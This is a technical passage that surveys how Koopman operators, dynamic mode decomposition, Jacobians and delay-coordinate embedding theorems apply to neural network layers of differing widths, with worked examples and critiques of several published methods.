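Liang and colleagues run the procedure ten times, check the rank of each random $B$, and average the resulting matrices. This makes the operator depend less on any one draw. Ten random 24-dimensional spaces will also generally cover all 64 input directions together, but averaging the fitted matrices can give a different result from fitting one matrix to the pooled data.

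Suppose the block is exactly linear and the analyst uses one starting point and the smallest matrix that fits. Each of the ten matrices is correct on 25 directions and sends the other 39 to zero. In directions perpendicular to the starting point, a random draw retains on average $24/63$ of the block's effect, so the mean of the ten matrices understates that effect by about 62%. Pooling the pairs $(y, f(y))$ from all ten runs before fitting would recover the block exactly. With 40 or more starting points in general position, the problem disappears for a linear block.

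Averaging doesn't remove the error for the block from 81 to 128, where $BA$ is a projection onto a random 81-dimensional space. Its average over many draws is $\tfrac{81}{128} I$, again assuming normally distributed entries. Averaging ten draws lowers the typical distance from the identity from 6.86 to about 4.5, but the averaged operator is systematically too small, by a factor that approaches 0.63. Liang and colleagues base credit on a determinant, and for an operator with 81 columns, a uniform factor of 0.63 scales the determinant by $0.63^{81}$, roughly $10^{-16}$. Multiplying the average by $128/81$ would correct the bias. The spread of the ten matrices would show how much of each operator comes from the alignment, but Liang and colleagues present results only for the mean.

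### Padding and principal components

Aswani and colleagues take a simpler approach and pad the output with $-1$ when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. For a layer with 8 inputs and 6 outputs, the last two entries of the final snapshot are $-1$, and deleting them removes the padding. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so the padding can't be confused with an activation.

Padding with zeros instead would be a special case of the method of Liang and colleagues, in which $A$ appends zeros and $B$ drops them. This case has error 0 and involves no random draw. Padding with $-1$ is slightly worse for a linear operator. A matrix that sends $x$ to a vector ending in $-1$ sends $2x$ to one ending in $-2$, so no matrix can produce the padding for both inputs. In plain least squares, each output entry has its own row of the matrix, so errors in the padded entries don't by themselves affect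 the others.

The amount of padding varies between layers, which complicates comparisons. Aswani and colleagues replaced three layers of a network that decides which half of a yin-yang symbol a point lies in, and the original accuracy was 98.4%:

| Layer replaced | Share of output entries that are padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 6 | 25% | 91.3% |
| 6 to 4 | 33% | 75.8% |
| 4 to 3 | 25% | 97.3% |

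They suggest that accuracy falls more when a layer's transformation is more complex. However, the worst result also has the most padding, and three layers are far too few to tell whether complexity or padding is responsible. Their digit classifier gives some evidence against padding as the main cause. Its three replaced layers each halve the width, yet the accuracies range from 92.0% to 95.8%. Those widths come from the appendix, but the main text lists different ones for the same network.

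Padding as they use it covers only layers that keep or reduce the width, so it excludes the first layer of the yin-yang network, which goes from 2 to 8. This exclusion matters because of a result that Kuntz explains in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*: under certain assumptions about the activation functions, networks whose widths only decrease can't approximate every continuous function. Networks that first widen and then narrow, like the yin-yang network and the 81-128-64-24-10 classifier, avoid this limit because of their widening layers, which padding doesn't cover.

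Another option is to keep the same number of principal components, the perpendicular directions in which recorded states vary most, at both ends of a block. Liang and colleagues mention this as a quick way to compute credit without alignment. The block from width 64 to width 24 allows at most 24 components, and using the same number throughout the classifier allows at most 10. However, the discarded directions may still matter a great deal to the output, even if they have little variance.

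Less obviously, using principal components also makes the operator's eigenvalues depend on arbitrary signs. The first component of one layer and the first component of the next are different quantities, and the sign of each is arbitrary. If we keep one component at each end, the operator is a single number, say 0.8, which is also its eigenvalue. Flipping the sign of the output component changes it to $-0.8$, even though the block is the same. Such flips don't change the singular values or the absolute value of the determinant, so principal components are better suited to computing a credit score than to interpreting the spectrum.

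### One space for all layers

One can also put all the layers into one long state instead of repairing each block. For the digit classifier, this state has $81 + 128 + 64 + 24 + 10 = 307$ entries, and each step moves every layer's content into the next layer. The operator is square and requires no alignment. But because each layer feeds only the next, the state is zero after five steps and every eigenvalue is 0. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) stacks the hidden activations in a model without recurrence, so it uses something other than the eigenvalues of a state matrix to find important directions.

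A learned latent space is more flexible. *Physics-Informed Koopman Network* (2022) describes a Koopman autoencoder, which trains an encoder to map the state into a space where a square matrix advances it, and a decoder to map it back. With layers of different widths, each width would need its own encoder, and the encoders could then compute the block's transformation in place of the matrix. If $f$ is invertible and $\varphi$ encodes its output, then using $\varphi \circ f$ to encode its input makes the matrix the identity. The prediction is perfect, but the matrix contains no information about the block. In *Course Correcting Koopman Representations*, Fathi, Gehring and colleagues (2023) found several limitations of long predictions in a latent space for ordinary dynamical systems, and proposed re-encoding the state periodically.

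Residual networks don't need any of this, because their states keep the same width throughout. Kuntz notes that this constant width restricts them to data with equal input and output dimensions unless one adds a linear layer at each end, in which case the width changes only at those layers. A mismatch also occurs if an analyst splits a transformer layer into smaller parts, because the feed-forward network inside it usually widens the state and then narrows it again.

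*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the constant width of image models, so no step requires a change of width. For each image, it averages the states of all patches at a given layer, scales the average to length 1, and fits a single square matrix that advances it through the depth of the network. It does the same separately for the classification token and for a group of auxiliary tokens. The averaging discards the differences between patches.

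Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fit one operator to all 36 layers of the language model Qwen2.5-3B, whose states have 2,048 entries throughout. The operator explains about 99% of the variance of the next state at the interior layers, but only 73% at the last layer and $-4\%$ at the first, which means that predicting zero would have been slightly better there. Because the width is constant, it can't explain the poor fit at the ends. Kayal and Dashti attribute the poor fit to nonlinearity, but a shared operator would also fit poorly at a linear layer that differs from the rest.

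### Keeping the operator rectangular

The remaining option is to accept that $K$ is a $24 \times 64$ matrix. It has no eigenvalues, but it has up to 24 nonzero singular values $\sigma_i$, with

$$K v_i = \sigma_i u_i.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular directions in the output space. From them we can see which combinations of the 64 inputs the fitted operator passes on most strongly and where it sends them. Because $v_i$ and $u_i$ belong to different spaces, the operator cannot map a direction to itself, so we can no longer interpret it in terms of growth, decay and oscillation.

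Singular values also depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but generally changes the singular values of both blocks.

Koopman theory itself doesn't require equal widths. Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-based generalization bound*, define the operator of a map $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^{d_1}$ to $\mathbb{R}^{d_2}$ by the usual formula $K_f g = g \circ f$. It takes a function of the $d_2$ outputs and returns a function of the $d_1$ inputs. If $K_j$ is the operator of layer $j$, and $g$ is the network's final function, the whole network is

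$$f = K_1 K_2 \cdots K_L\, g.$$

The operators act from the last layer back to the first, and neighbouring ones can be composed whatever the layers' widths. Hashimoto and colleagues bound the norm of each operator to limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. They don't fit the operators to data. *Why High-rank Neural Networks Generalize* (2025) and *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks* (2026) also define Koopman operators between spaces of different dimension.

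Narrowing layers cause the difficulty in this setting. The weights of a layer from 64 to 24 discard at least 40 input directions, so a function of the 24 outputs, seen as a function of the 64 inputs, is constant along those directions. The function spaces that Hashimoto and colleagues use contain only functions that fade to zero far from the origin, so the result falls outside the space and the operator becomes unbounded. One of their repairs carries the discarded coordinates along. If the weights have full rank, the layer then returns $24 + 40 = 64$ numbers. Applied throughout the digit classifier, the same repair gives 128 outputs at every layer from the second onward: $64+64$, then $24+40+64$, then $10+14+40+64$. The widths then agree and no information is lost, but the entries still mean different things from one layer to the next, so the eigenvalues of a square matrix built this way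 would depend on the order in which we list the entries.

The published results don't show which remedy works best. Liang and colleagues test only their alignment, and Aswani and colleagues test only padding, on different networks. A fair comparison would apply each method, along with a plain regression of the 24 outputs on the 64 inputs, to the same 64-to-24 block and measure the error on activations the network actually produces. No other matrix can have a smaller squared error than the regression on the activations used for fitting, so any advantage of alignment would have to appear on new data or in the effects of interventions.

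## Linear approximations of a layer: fitted operators and Jacobians

A layer can be approximated linearly by regressing its outputs on its inputs, or by taking its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives at one input. The regression fits all the inputs in a data set at once, while the Jacobian describes the response to very small changes around a single input, so the two matrices can differ greatly for the same layer. Kayal and Dashti preferred a fitted operator because they wanted to describe how a language model processes a whole topic, and a Jacobian changes from one input to the next. Liang and colleagues also compute a "Jacobian", but theirs is the derivative of the product of all the fitted matrices with respect to one of them. It is part of their credit score and involves no derivative of the network itself.

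### Dynamic mode decomposition step by step

Given $M$ transitions, each from a state $x_j$ to its successor $y_j$, DMD computes a matrix and its spectrum as follows.

1. Write the states as the columns of a matrix $X$ and their successors, in the same order, as the columns of $Y$. The matrix $K$ that minimises $\|Y - KX\|_F$ is $K = YX^+$. If several matrices do equally well, this formula picks the smallest.
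2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $X$ and keep only the $r$ largest singular values, so that $X \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top$. The pseudoinverse divides by the singular values, so very small ones would amplify noise.
3. Form the reduced operator $\tilde K = U_r^\top Y V_r \Sigma_r^{-1}$, which has only $r$ rows and columns. Kayal and Dashti use $r = 100$ for states of width 2,048.
4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, $\tilde K w = \lambda w$. Each eigenvector gives a mode $\phi = Y V_r \Sigma_r^{-1} w$, a direction in the original state space that the fitted operator multiplies by $\lambda$.

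Applying the operator $k$ times to a mode multiplies it by $\lambda^k$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ can be complex. The mode dies out if $\lambda$ lies inside the unit circle ($|\lambda| = 1$) and grows if $\lambda$ lies outside it. After 36 applications, an eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves about 2% of the mode, while an eigenvalue of 1.1 enlarges it 31-fold. On the circle, $\lambda = 1$ leaves the mode unchanged, $\lambda = -1$ flips its sign at every step, and a complex pair makes the state oscillate without growing or shrinking.

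These long-run statements have limited use for a block that the network applies once. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has only the eigenvalue 0.5, so every state eventually dies out. But its first application sends $(0,1)$ to $(10, 0.5)$, which is ten times as long. Singular values describe the effect of one application better than eigenvalues do.

DMD in this form has no constant term. Any matrix sends the zero vector to zero, whereas a layer with biases generally does not. This is why no single multiplier gave the true slope in the earlier example $x \mapsto x/2 + 1$. Appending a constant 1 to the state solves the problem exactly:

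$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \mapsto \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are now 0.5, which is the slope, and 1, which comes from the appended constant. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Kayal and Dashti include a constant in their formulas, so their operators have to approximate biases with slopes, and this can distort the eigenvalues.

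### A perfect fit to any map

With too few transitions, a fit has no error whatever the block does. Take the single transition $(3,1) \to (2,2)$ of the toy block $f_1$. The formula $YX^+$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which reproduces the transition exactly. At $(1,3)$ this matrix predicts $(1.2, 1.2)$, but the block returns $(0,2)$.

The same happens with one trajectory of 49 snapshots in 64 dimensions. It has 48 transitions, so each row of $K$ has 64 unknown entries and only 48 equations to satisfy. If the 48 starting states are linearly independent, then $X^+X = I$ and

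$$KX = YX^+X = Y.$$

This argument doesn't depend on the block, so replacing the recorded successors with random numbers would still give a perfect fit. The data don't determine the operator in 16 dimensions, and the pseudoinverse sets it to zero there.

Whether this happens in the procedure of Liang and colleagues depends on the block. For their layer from width 64 to width 24, the alignment confines the 48 starting states to at most 25 dimensions, so a perfect fit is not automatic. A block of two layers with widths 64, 24 and 64 has the same smallest width, so the rule again prescribes 49 snapshots. But this block needs no alignment, and the ReLU in its second layer can spread the states over all 64 dimensions, so a single starting point can give zero error for almost any weights. Two starting points give 96 transitions, which is too many to guarantee a perfect fit. Liang and colleagues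 mention feeding in a batch of inputs but do not give its size. In any case, the relevant error is the one on transitions left out of the fit.

### Jacobians and linear regions

For a layer $f(x) = \sigma(Wx + b)$, the Jacobian at $x$ is

$$J(x) = D(x)\,W,$$

where, as Moon writes it, $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the activation function at each unit. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. As long as no unit switches on or off, $D$ stays the same and the layer is exactly affine:

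$$f(x') = Jx' + Db.$$

The block $f_1(a,b) = (\max(0, a-b),\ \max(0, a+b-2))$ has two units, which divide the plane into four regions along the lines $a = b$ and $a + b = 2$:

| Region | Jacobian | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| $a>b$, $a+b>2$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(0,-2)$ |
| $a<b$, $a+b>2$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(0,-2)$ |
| $a>b$, $a+b<2$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(0,0)$ |
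| $a<b$, $a+b<2$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(0,0)$ |

The input $(3,1)$ lies in the first region. The Jacobian and offset from that point give $(5,3)$ at $(5,0)$, which is the block's exact output. At $(1,3)$, in the second region, they give $(-2,2)$ instead of $(0,2)$. The nearest boundary is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ away from $(3,1)$, so the approximation is exact for any smaller change to the input. The Jacobian at $(3,1)$ does not show which units switch beyond the boundary.

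A Jacobian also predicts the effect of the edit from the first section more accurately than a fit. Setting the second entry of $(2,2)$ to zero gave an output of 4 in the network and 2 with the fitted matrix $M$. The Jacobian of $f_2$ at $(2,2)$, with its offset, predicts $(4,-1)$ instead of $(4,0)$, which gives an output of 5. The first entry is right because the first unit stays active. The second unit switches off when $b$ falls below 1, so the prediction is exact only for edits that keep $b$ at or above 1.

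Large layers have far too many regions to list. If the 64-to-24 layer uses ReLUs and the rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent, it splits its input space into $2^{24}$ regions, about 16.8 million, although inputs from a preceding ReLU layer may not reach all of them. Layers with smooth activation functions have no such regions. Their Jacobians change continuously, and the linear approximation is exact only in the limit of small changes.

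Researchers compute Jacobians by automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients during training. *Chaos in reason* does this for a trained language model, one sub-block at a time, because the Jacobian for a full sequence would take too much memory. For 1,000 tokens of 2,048 numbers each, that Jacobian would have about $4.2 \times 10^{12}$ entries.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) obtains exact Jacobians for the feed-forward and normalisation parts. These parts act on each token separately, so each Jacobian has one row and one column per entry of a single token's state.

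### One ReLU, several slopes

A single ReLU unit shows how the two approximations can differ. If its input $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the least-squares line has slope $\operatorname{Cov}(x, \max(0,x))/\operatorname{Var}(x)$. Only positive inputs contribute to the covariance, and by symmetry they contribute half of $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$, so the slope is $1/2$. The intercept is the mean output, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. The line explains about 73% of the output's variance, but its slope never matches the unit's Jacobian, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones.

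Changing the inputs changes the line, while the unit stays the same:

| Distribution of inputs | Slope | Intercept | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean $-1$, variance 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Normal, mean $0$, variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Normal, mean $1$, variance 1 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Standard normal, positive values only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A fitted operator therefore describes a layer together with a data distribution. The fit in the last row is perfect, but it does not show that the unit blocks negative inputs.

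Leaving out the constant matters here too. For the standard normal input, the best line through the origin still has slope $1/2$, but $R^2$ drops from 0.73 to 0.27. Kayal and Dashti define variance explained as one minus the squared relative error, which compares the fit with predicting zero rather than the mean. By that definition, the same line scores 0.50.

Their results also show how strongly fitted operators depend on data. They fitted a separate operator to one model's states for each of 57 exam subjects, with the same weights throughout, and compared the subspaces spanned by the 50 leading modes. For 72% of subjects, the nearest neighbour came from the same broad category, such as humanities, compared with 24% by chance. This match may reflect where the states lie as much as how the model transforms them, because the formula in step 4 makes every mode a combination of recorded successor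 states. Two subjects whose states occupy different directions would therefore get different modes even if the network applied exactly the same linear map to both.

### When the average Jacobian equals the fitted slope

In the first three rows of the table, the slope equals the share of positive inputs. This share is also the average Jacobian, since the unit's slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Stein's lemma says that the agreement holds for any normal distribution and for any map that is smooth enough and does not grow too fast. If $h$ is normal with covariance $\Sigma$, then

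$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \operatorname{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is the least-squares slope of a fit with a constant term.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive this by integration by parts. For any smooth density $p$, moving the derivative from $f$ to $p$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^\top\big], \qquad s(h) = \nabla \log p(h).$$

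For a normal density with mean $\mu$, $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and substituting this yields the lemma. For other densities, $s$ has an additional part $r(h)$, and the fitted slope exceeds the average Jacobian by exactly

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

This gap can be large. Suppose the input to a ReLU is $-1$ nine times out of ten and $9$ otherwise. The least-squares line passes through $(-1, 0)$ and $(9, 9)$, so it fits perfectly with a slope of 0.9. The average Jacobian is 0.1, because only one input in ten is positive. A line with slope 0.1 and the best possible intercept explains 21% of the variance. Replacing each input value with a narrow, smooth distribution around it would hardly change these numbers.

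This matters in practice for the Jacobian lens, a tool that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. It averages the Jacobians from an intermediate layer of a language model to its last layer over many texts and positions, and uses the result to translate intermediate states into words. Yan and colleagues interpret the average as an approximation to the least-squares map. In Qwen3-8B, they find that both sources of error, nonlinearity and departure from normality, shrink as the intermediate layer approaches the last one. Their formula for the total error adds $\|\Delta\|_F^2$ to the squared error of the best fit, but the correct term is $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta \Sigma \Delta^\top)$, because the additional error also depends on how widely the inputs vary. In the example above, the correct term is 5.76, whereas their formula gives 0.64.

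Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, 2026) object that transformer states are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The example with $-1$ and $9$ suggests that such outliers can make the two slopes differ considerably. They also note that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it, just as a ReLU's slope can average $1/2$ although it is only ever 0 or 1. For each input direction, they write the size of the average Jacobian's response as the typical size of the individual responses times two factors between 0 and 1, which measure how well the responses agree across later positions in the text and across contexts. A direction's effect can therefore be strong in every text but cancel out in the average because it reverses from one text to another.

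### Language models as linear maps at one input

A ReLU network without biases has no offset, so $f(x) = J(x)\,x$ in every region. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) obtains a similar formula for language models of the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Their linear layers have no biases, but the models also contain normalisation, attention and smooth gated activations. Each of these operations has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input. Attention, for instance, computes weights from the tokens and uses them to combine linear functions of the same tokens.

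Golden runs the model on a text, freezes every $A(x)$ at the value it took, and differentiates only the linear path that remains. This gives one matrix $J_i^+$ for each token, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. With $x_i$ the vector that represents token $i$ at the input, the model's final state is

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

The relative error is below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision, so the remaining error is essentially rounding error. The computation takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens in a model with 3 billion parameters and must be repeated for every new text.

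The ordinary Jacobian $J(x)$ fails to reconstruct the output, as a normalisation layer illustrates. The layer divides a vector by its overall size, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. The ordinary Jacobian correctly gives a derivative of zero in the direction of $x$, but this means that $J(x)\,x = 0$, not the output. The detached Jacobian, which holds the divisor constant, reconstructs the output exactly but wrongly implies that doubling the input doubles the output.

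A matrix that is right only about the value is also far from unique. Consider a gated unit with two inputs, $g(a,b) = \operatorname{Swish}(a)\,b$, where $\operatorname{Swish}(a) = a \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}(a)$. For units of this kind in Llama 3, Golden freezes the Swish factor. One could equally freeze $\operatorname{sigmoid}(a)\,b$ and leave the remaining factor $a$ free. At $(1,1)$ the true output is 0.73, and raising $a$ to 1.1 increases it by 0.094:

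| Matrix computed at $(1,1)$ | Entries | Predicted output | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish factor frozen | $(0,\ 0.73)$ | 0.73 | 0 |
| $\operatorname{sigmoid}(a)\,b$ frozen | $(0.73,\ 0)$ | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| Ordinary Jacobian, no offset | $(0.93,\ 0.73)$ | 1.66 | 0.093 |

Both frozen versions reproduce the output exactly, but one attributes all of it to $b$ and the other all of it to $a$, so we can't use reconstruction accuracy to choose between them.

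This ambiguity limits what can be concluded from the matrices. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden translates their leading singular vectors into words. The input vectors give "bridge" and "Marin", and the output vectors give likely continuations such as "most". The results are suggestive, but a different choice of what to freeze could give different input directions. Golden also computes a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixes its output into the intermediate states for unrelated prompts. In pilot examples with three models, the continuations then mention the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the matrix encodes the concept, but it does not test whether the matrix predicts how the original model responds to a changed input.

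Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and becomes "extremely different" a short distance away. The later version therefore calls the maps "pointwise" rather than "locally" linear. Golden considers this a minor limitation because real texts supply only a discrete set of input vectors. However, replacing one word with another is already a jump between two of those vectors. If "Marin" becomes "Oakland", the vector for that token changes, and so do the attention weights and divisors frozen inside the matrices for the other tokens. The old matrices account for the new vector but not for the new attention weights and divisors.

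## Delay coordinates and the embedding theorems

Experimenters can often record only one quantity, such as the temperature at one point in a fluid, while the state that produces it is hidden and has many more dimensions. Delay coordinates stack several successive measurements of that quantity into one vector, which can make up for the missing measurements. Liang and colleagues cite the theorem behind this technique to justify the number of snapshots they record, and Aswani and colleagues build their linear operators on stacked snapshots. But anyone can read every activation in a trained network, so it isn't obvious what the theorem contributes.

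### One measurement, repeated

Suppose a point moves around a circle by 60 degrees per step, and an observer records only its horizontal position, the cosine of its angle. Starting from angle zero, the record is

$$1,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ -1,\ -0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ \dots$$

A single value does not determine the next one, because the first $0.5$ is followed by $-0.5$ and the second by $1$. Two successive values do, because the pair $(1, 0.5)$ means the point is on the upper half of the circle and moving left, while $(-0.5, 0.5)$ means it is on the lower half and moving right.

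Floris Takens proved a general version in 1981. Let the hidden state $x$ lie in a compact smooth space of dimension $d$ (compact means, roughly, closed and bounded), let $f$ be the map that advances it, and let $\psi$ be an observable that returns one number. The delay vector of $x$ is

$$\big(\psi(x),\ \psi(f(x)),\ \psi(f^2(x)),\ \dots,\ \psi(f^{2d}(x))\big),$$

where $f^k$ means $f$ applied $k$ times. The theorem requires $f$ to be smooth with a smooth inverse. As Kato (2020), in *Takens-type reconstruction theorems of one-sided dynamical systems on compact metric spaces*, states it, the map from $x$ to its delay vector is then an embedding for an open and dense set of pairs $(f, \psi)$. An embedding gives different states different vectors and loses no direction of movement. "Open and dense" means that an arbitrarily small change turns any bad pair into a good one, and that a good pair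 stays good under small enough changes.

The number $2d+1$ comes from counting dimensions. If two curves cross in a plane, moving one slightly typically just moves the crossing, but in three-dimensional space it separates them. Two $d$-dimensional surfaces in $n$ dimensions typically meet in a set of dimension $2d-n$. This is negative once $n$ reaches $2d+1$, which means the surfaces typically don't meet. For the circle this gives three measurements, although two were enough. In 1991, Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli extended the result to fractal attractors (the sets on which many chaotic systems settle), for which the number of measurements must be greater than twice the fractal's box-counting dimension.

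Stark (1999), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing*, explains that sliding the window forward by one measurement gives the same dynamical system as $f$ in different coordinates. Periodic orbits, fixed points and the eigenvalues at those points carry over, so we can estimate them without observing the state.

For a given map $f$, it is enough that $f$ has finitely many periodic orbits shorter than the window, each with distinct eigenvalues. The eigenvalue condition is nearly necessary. Stark shows that if the derivative at a fixed point has two independent eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, no observable works. The block that doubles its input, from the section on time steps, is such a case, because its derivative at the fixed point zero is $2I$. Near zero, a smooth observable is approximately $\psi(0) + p^\top x$ for some vector $p$, so the delay vector differs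 from its value at zero by about $p^\top x$ times $(1, 2, 4, \dots)$. To this approximation, it depends only on the single number $p^\top x$, however long the window is. A ReLU layer with identity weights and no constants violates the finiteness condition, because every nonnegative state is a fixed point.

### Hankel matrices, and when delays make a system linear

Placing successive windows side by side gives a Hankel matrix. With windows of two, the first six values of the circle example become

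$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & -1 & -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying DMD to the columns of $H$ instead of the single values gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with no error. The first row only copies a value that the window already contains. The second row computes the next value as the current one minus the previous one. The eigenvalues, $(1 \pm i\sqrt3)/2$, lie on the unit circle at angles of plus and minus 60 degrees, as they should for a steady rotation. Without delays, the best single multiplier over a full turn is 0.5, which wrongly predicts that the oscillation dies out.

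If each snapshot is a vector, the entries of the Hankel matrix become blocks. Klus and Zhu (2024), in *Data-driven network analysis using local delay embeddings*, write the resulting model for a window of $s$ snapshots as

$$x(k+s) = W_{s-1}\,x(k+s-1) + \dots + W_1\,x(k+1) + W_0\,x(k).$$

Only the matrices $W_i$ need fitting, since the rest of the operator shifts the window.

A circle is an easy case because rotation is already linear. The two-variable map from the first section is not:

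$$x_1 \mapsto 0.5\,x_1, \qquad x_2 \mapsto 0.05\,x_2 + 0.2\,x_1^2.$$

Suppose we record only $x_2$, starting from the state $(2,1)$. The values are $1$, $0.85$, $0.2425$, $0.062125$ and so on, and they satisfy

$$s_{k+2} = 0.3\,s_{k+1} - 0.0125\,s_k$$

exactly. For instance, $0.3 \times 0.85 - 0.0125 \times 1 = 0.2425$. To see why, split $x_2$ into $(x_2 - x_1^2) + x_1^2$. The map multiplies the first part by 0.05 and the second by 0.25, and the two coefficients of the recurrence are the sum of these multipliers and minus their product. The delays have made a nonlinear system linear, and nobody had to guess that $x_1^2$ was the missing coordinate.

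This works whenever the span of a finite set of observables is invariant under the Koopman operator and the measurement is a linear combination of those observables. Klus and Zhu use that fact to extend their results from linear systems to nonlinear ones. They also formulate a condition, localizability, under which a local measurement contains the global dynamics. In effect, every coordinate of the linear system must eventually influence the measured coordinate in a distinct way. The example violates this condition because only the square of $x_1$ affects $x_2$. The starting states $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$ therefore give identical records, and the eigenvalue 0.5 of the original system never appears.

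Takens's theorem guarantees only that some function takes a long enough window to the next measurement. That function can be as nonlinear as the original map, or more so. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Bhat and Munch, 2022) gives an example with two interacting species, each of which follows a quadratic rule. Bhat and Munch assume that only one species is counted, and eliminate the other algebraically. Two past counts then determine the next count exactly, but the formula is no longer quadratic because it divides by an earlier count. Bhat and Munch call it "highly nonlinear".

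There are two separate reasons to use delays. One is to recover hidden variables, which is the subject of the embedding theorem. The other is to make the dynamics linear, but exact linearity requires a finite closed set of observables, which is rare. A longer window also gives a regression more inputs, so the fitting error on a fixed set of transitions cannot increase, even when neither reason applies. Good forecasts are weak evidence of an embedding. *Prediction in Projection* (Garland, 2018) shows on a range of systems that models built from incomplete reconstructions can predict surprisingly well.

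### Checking the conditions against a layer

The embedding theorems require the same map to act at every step. Iterating one block on its own output meets this requirement, but following a state through the successive layers of a network does not. The chain of separately trained layers that Aswani and colleagues insert also fails to meet it.

Making the layer number part of the state, as in the section on time steps, doesn't rescue the theorem. Stark explains why for forced systems, in which a second system $y$ drives the one of interest:

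$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = g(y_t).$$

The theorem holds for typical systems, but a typical system close to this one has a $g$ that also depends on $x$ and a measurement that also depends on $y$. In a network, the layer counter would then depend on the activations. Stark therefore proves versions within the class of forced systems, one for unknown forcing and one for forcing that the experimenter can track. Both require $f$ to be invertible in $x$ for every $y$, and $g$ to be invertible. A counter that stops at the last layer is not invertible, because the last two layer numbers have the same successor. If the counter wrapped around to the first layer, the forcing would be periodic, and Stark's conditions exclude forcing that repeats after a small number of measurements.

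Stark, Broomhead and Davies (2003), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing*, study a case closer to a network. They prove embedding theorems for arbitrary and random forcing, including iterated function systems, where each step applies one map from a given collection. Gibson and Lamb (2025), in *Learning iterated function systems from time series of partial observations*, developed a method for learning such systems from delay vectors. A feed-forward network also applies a different map at each step, but in a fixed order and once each per input. The rule that takes one window to the next therefore changes with depth, and adding delays produces a single rule only if the depth can be determined from the windows themselves.

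Most ReLU layers also fail the invertibility requirement. The toy block $f_1$ sends every state with $a<b$ and $a+b<2$ to $(0,0)$, where it stays. For example, with the observable $a+b$ and the five measurements that the theorem prescribes for $d=2$, the states $(0,1)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$ both have the delay vector $(1,0,0,0,0)$. Another observable might separate these two, but no continuous observable separates all the states in this region. They all reach $(0,0)$ after one step, so their delay vectors can differ only in the first entry, and a continuous observable must take the same value at some two points of a two-dimensional region.

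In *The reconstruction theorem for endomorphisms*, Takens (2002) acknowledges that the original theorem is wrong for maps without an inverse and proves a replacement. Under the new theorem, the $2d+1$ measurements typically determine $f^{2d}(x)$, the state at the last measurement, but not the initial state $x$. The last state is enough for prediction because it determines all later states. The theorem also justifies the usual methods of estimating an attractor's dimension and entropy. However, the last state isn't enough to trace an output back to the activations that entered the block, as an explanation often must.

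Takens's replacement still assumes the map is smooth, and ReLU layers are not. Kato proves similar results for maps that are only continuous, on a large class of spaces. But Kato's version for a fixed map requires the states that end up at any one point to form a zero-dimensional set, and $f_1$ sends a whole region to $(0,0)$. The general theorem covers maps arbitrarily close to such a layer, but not the layer itself.

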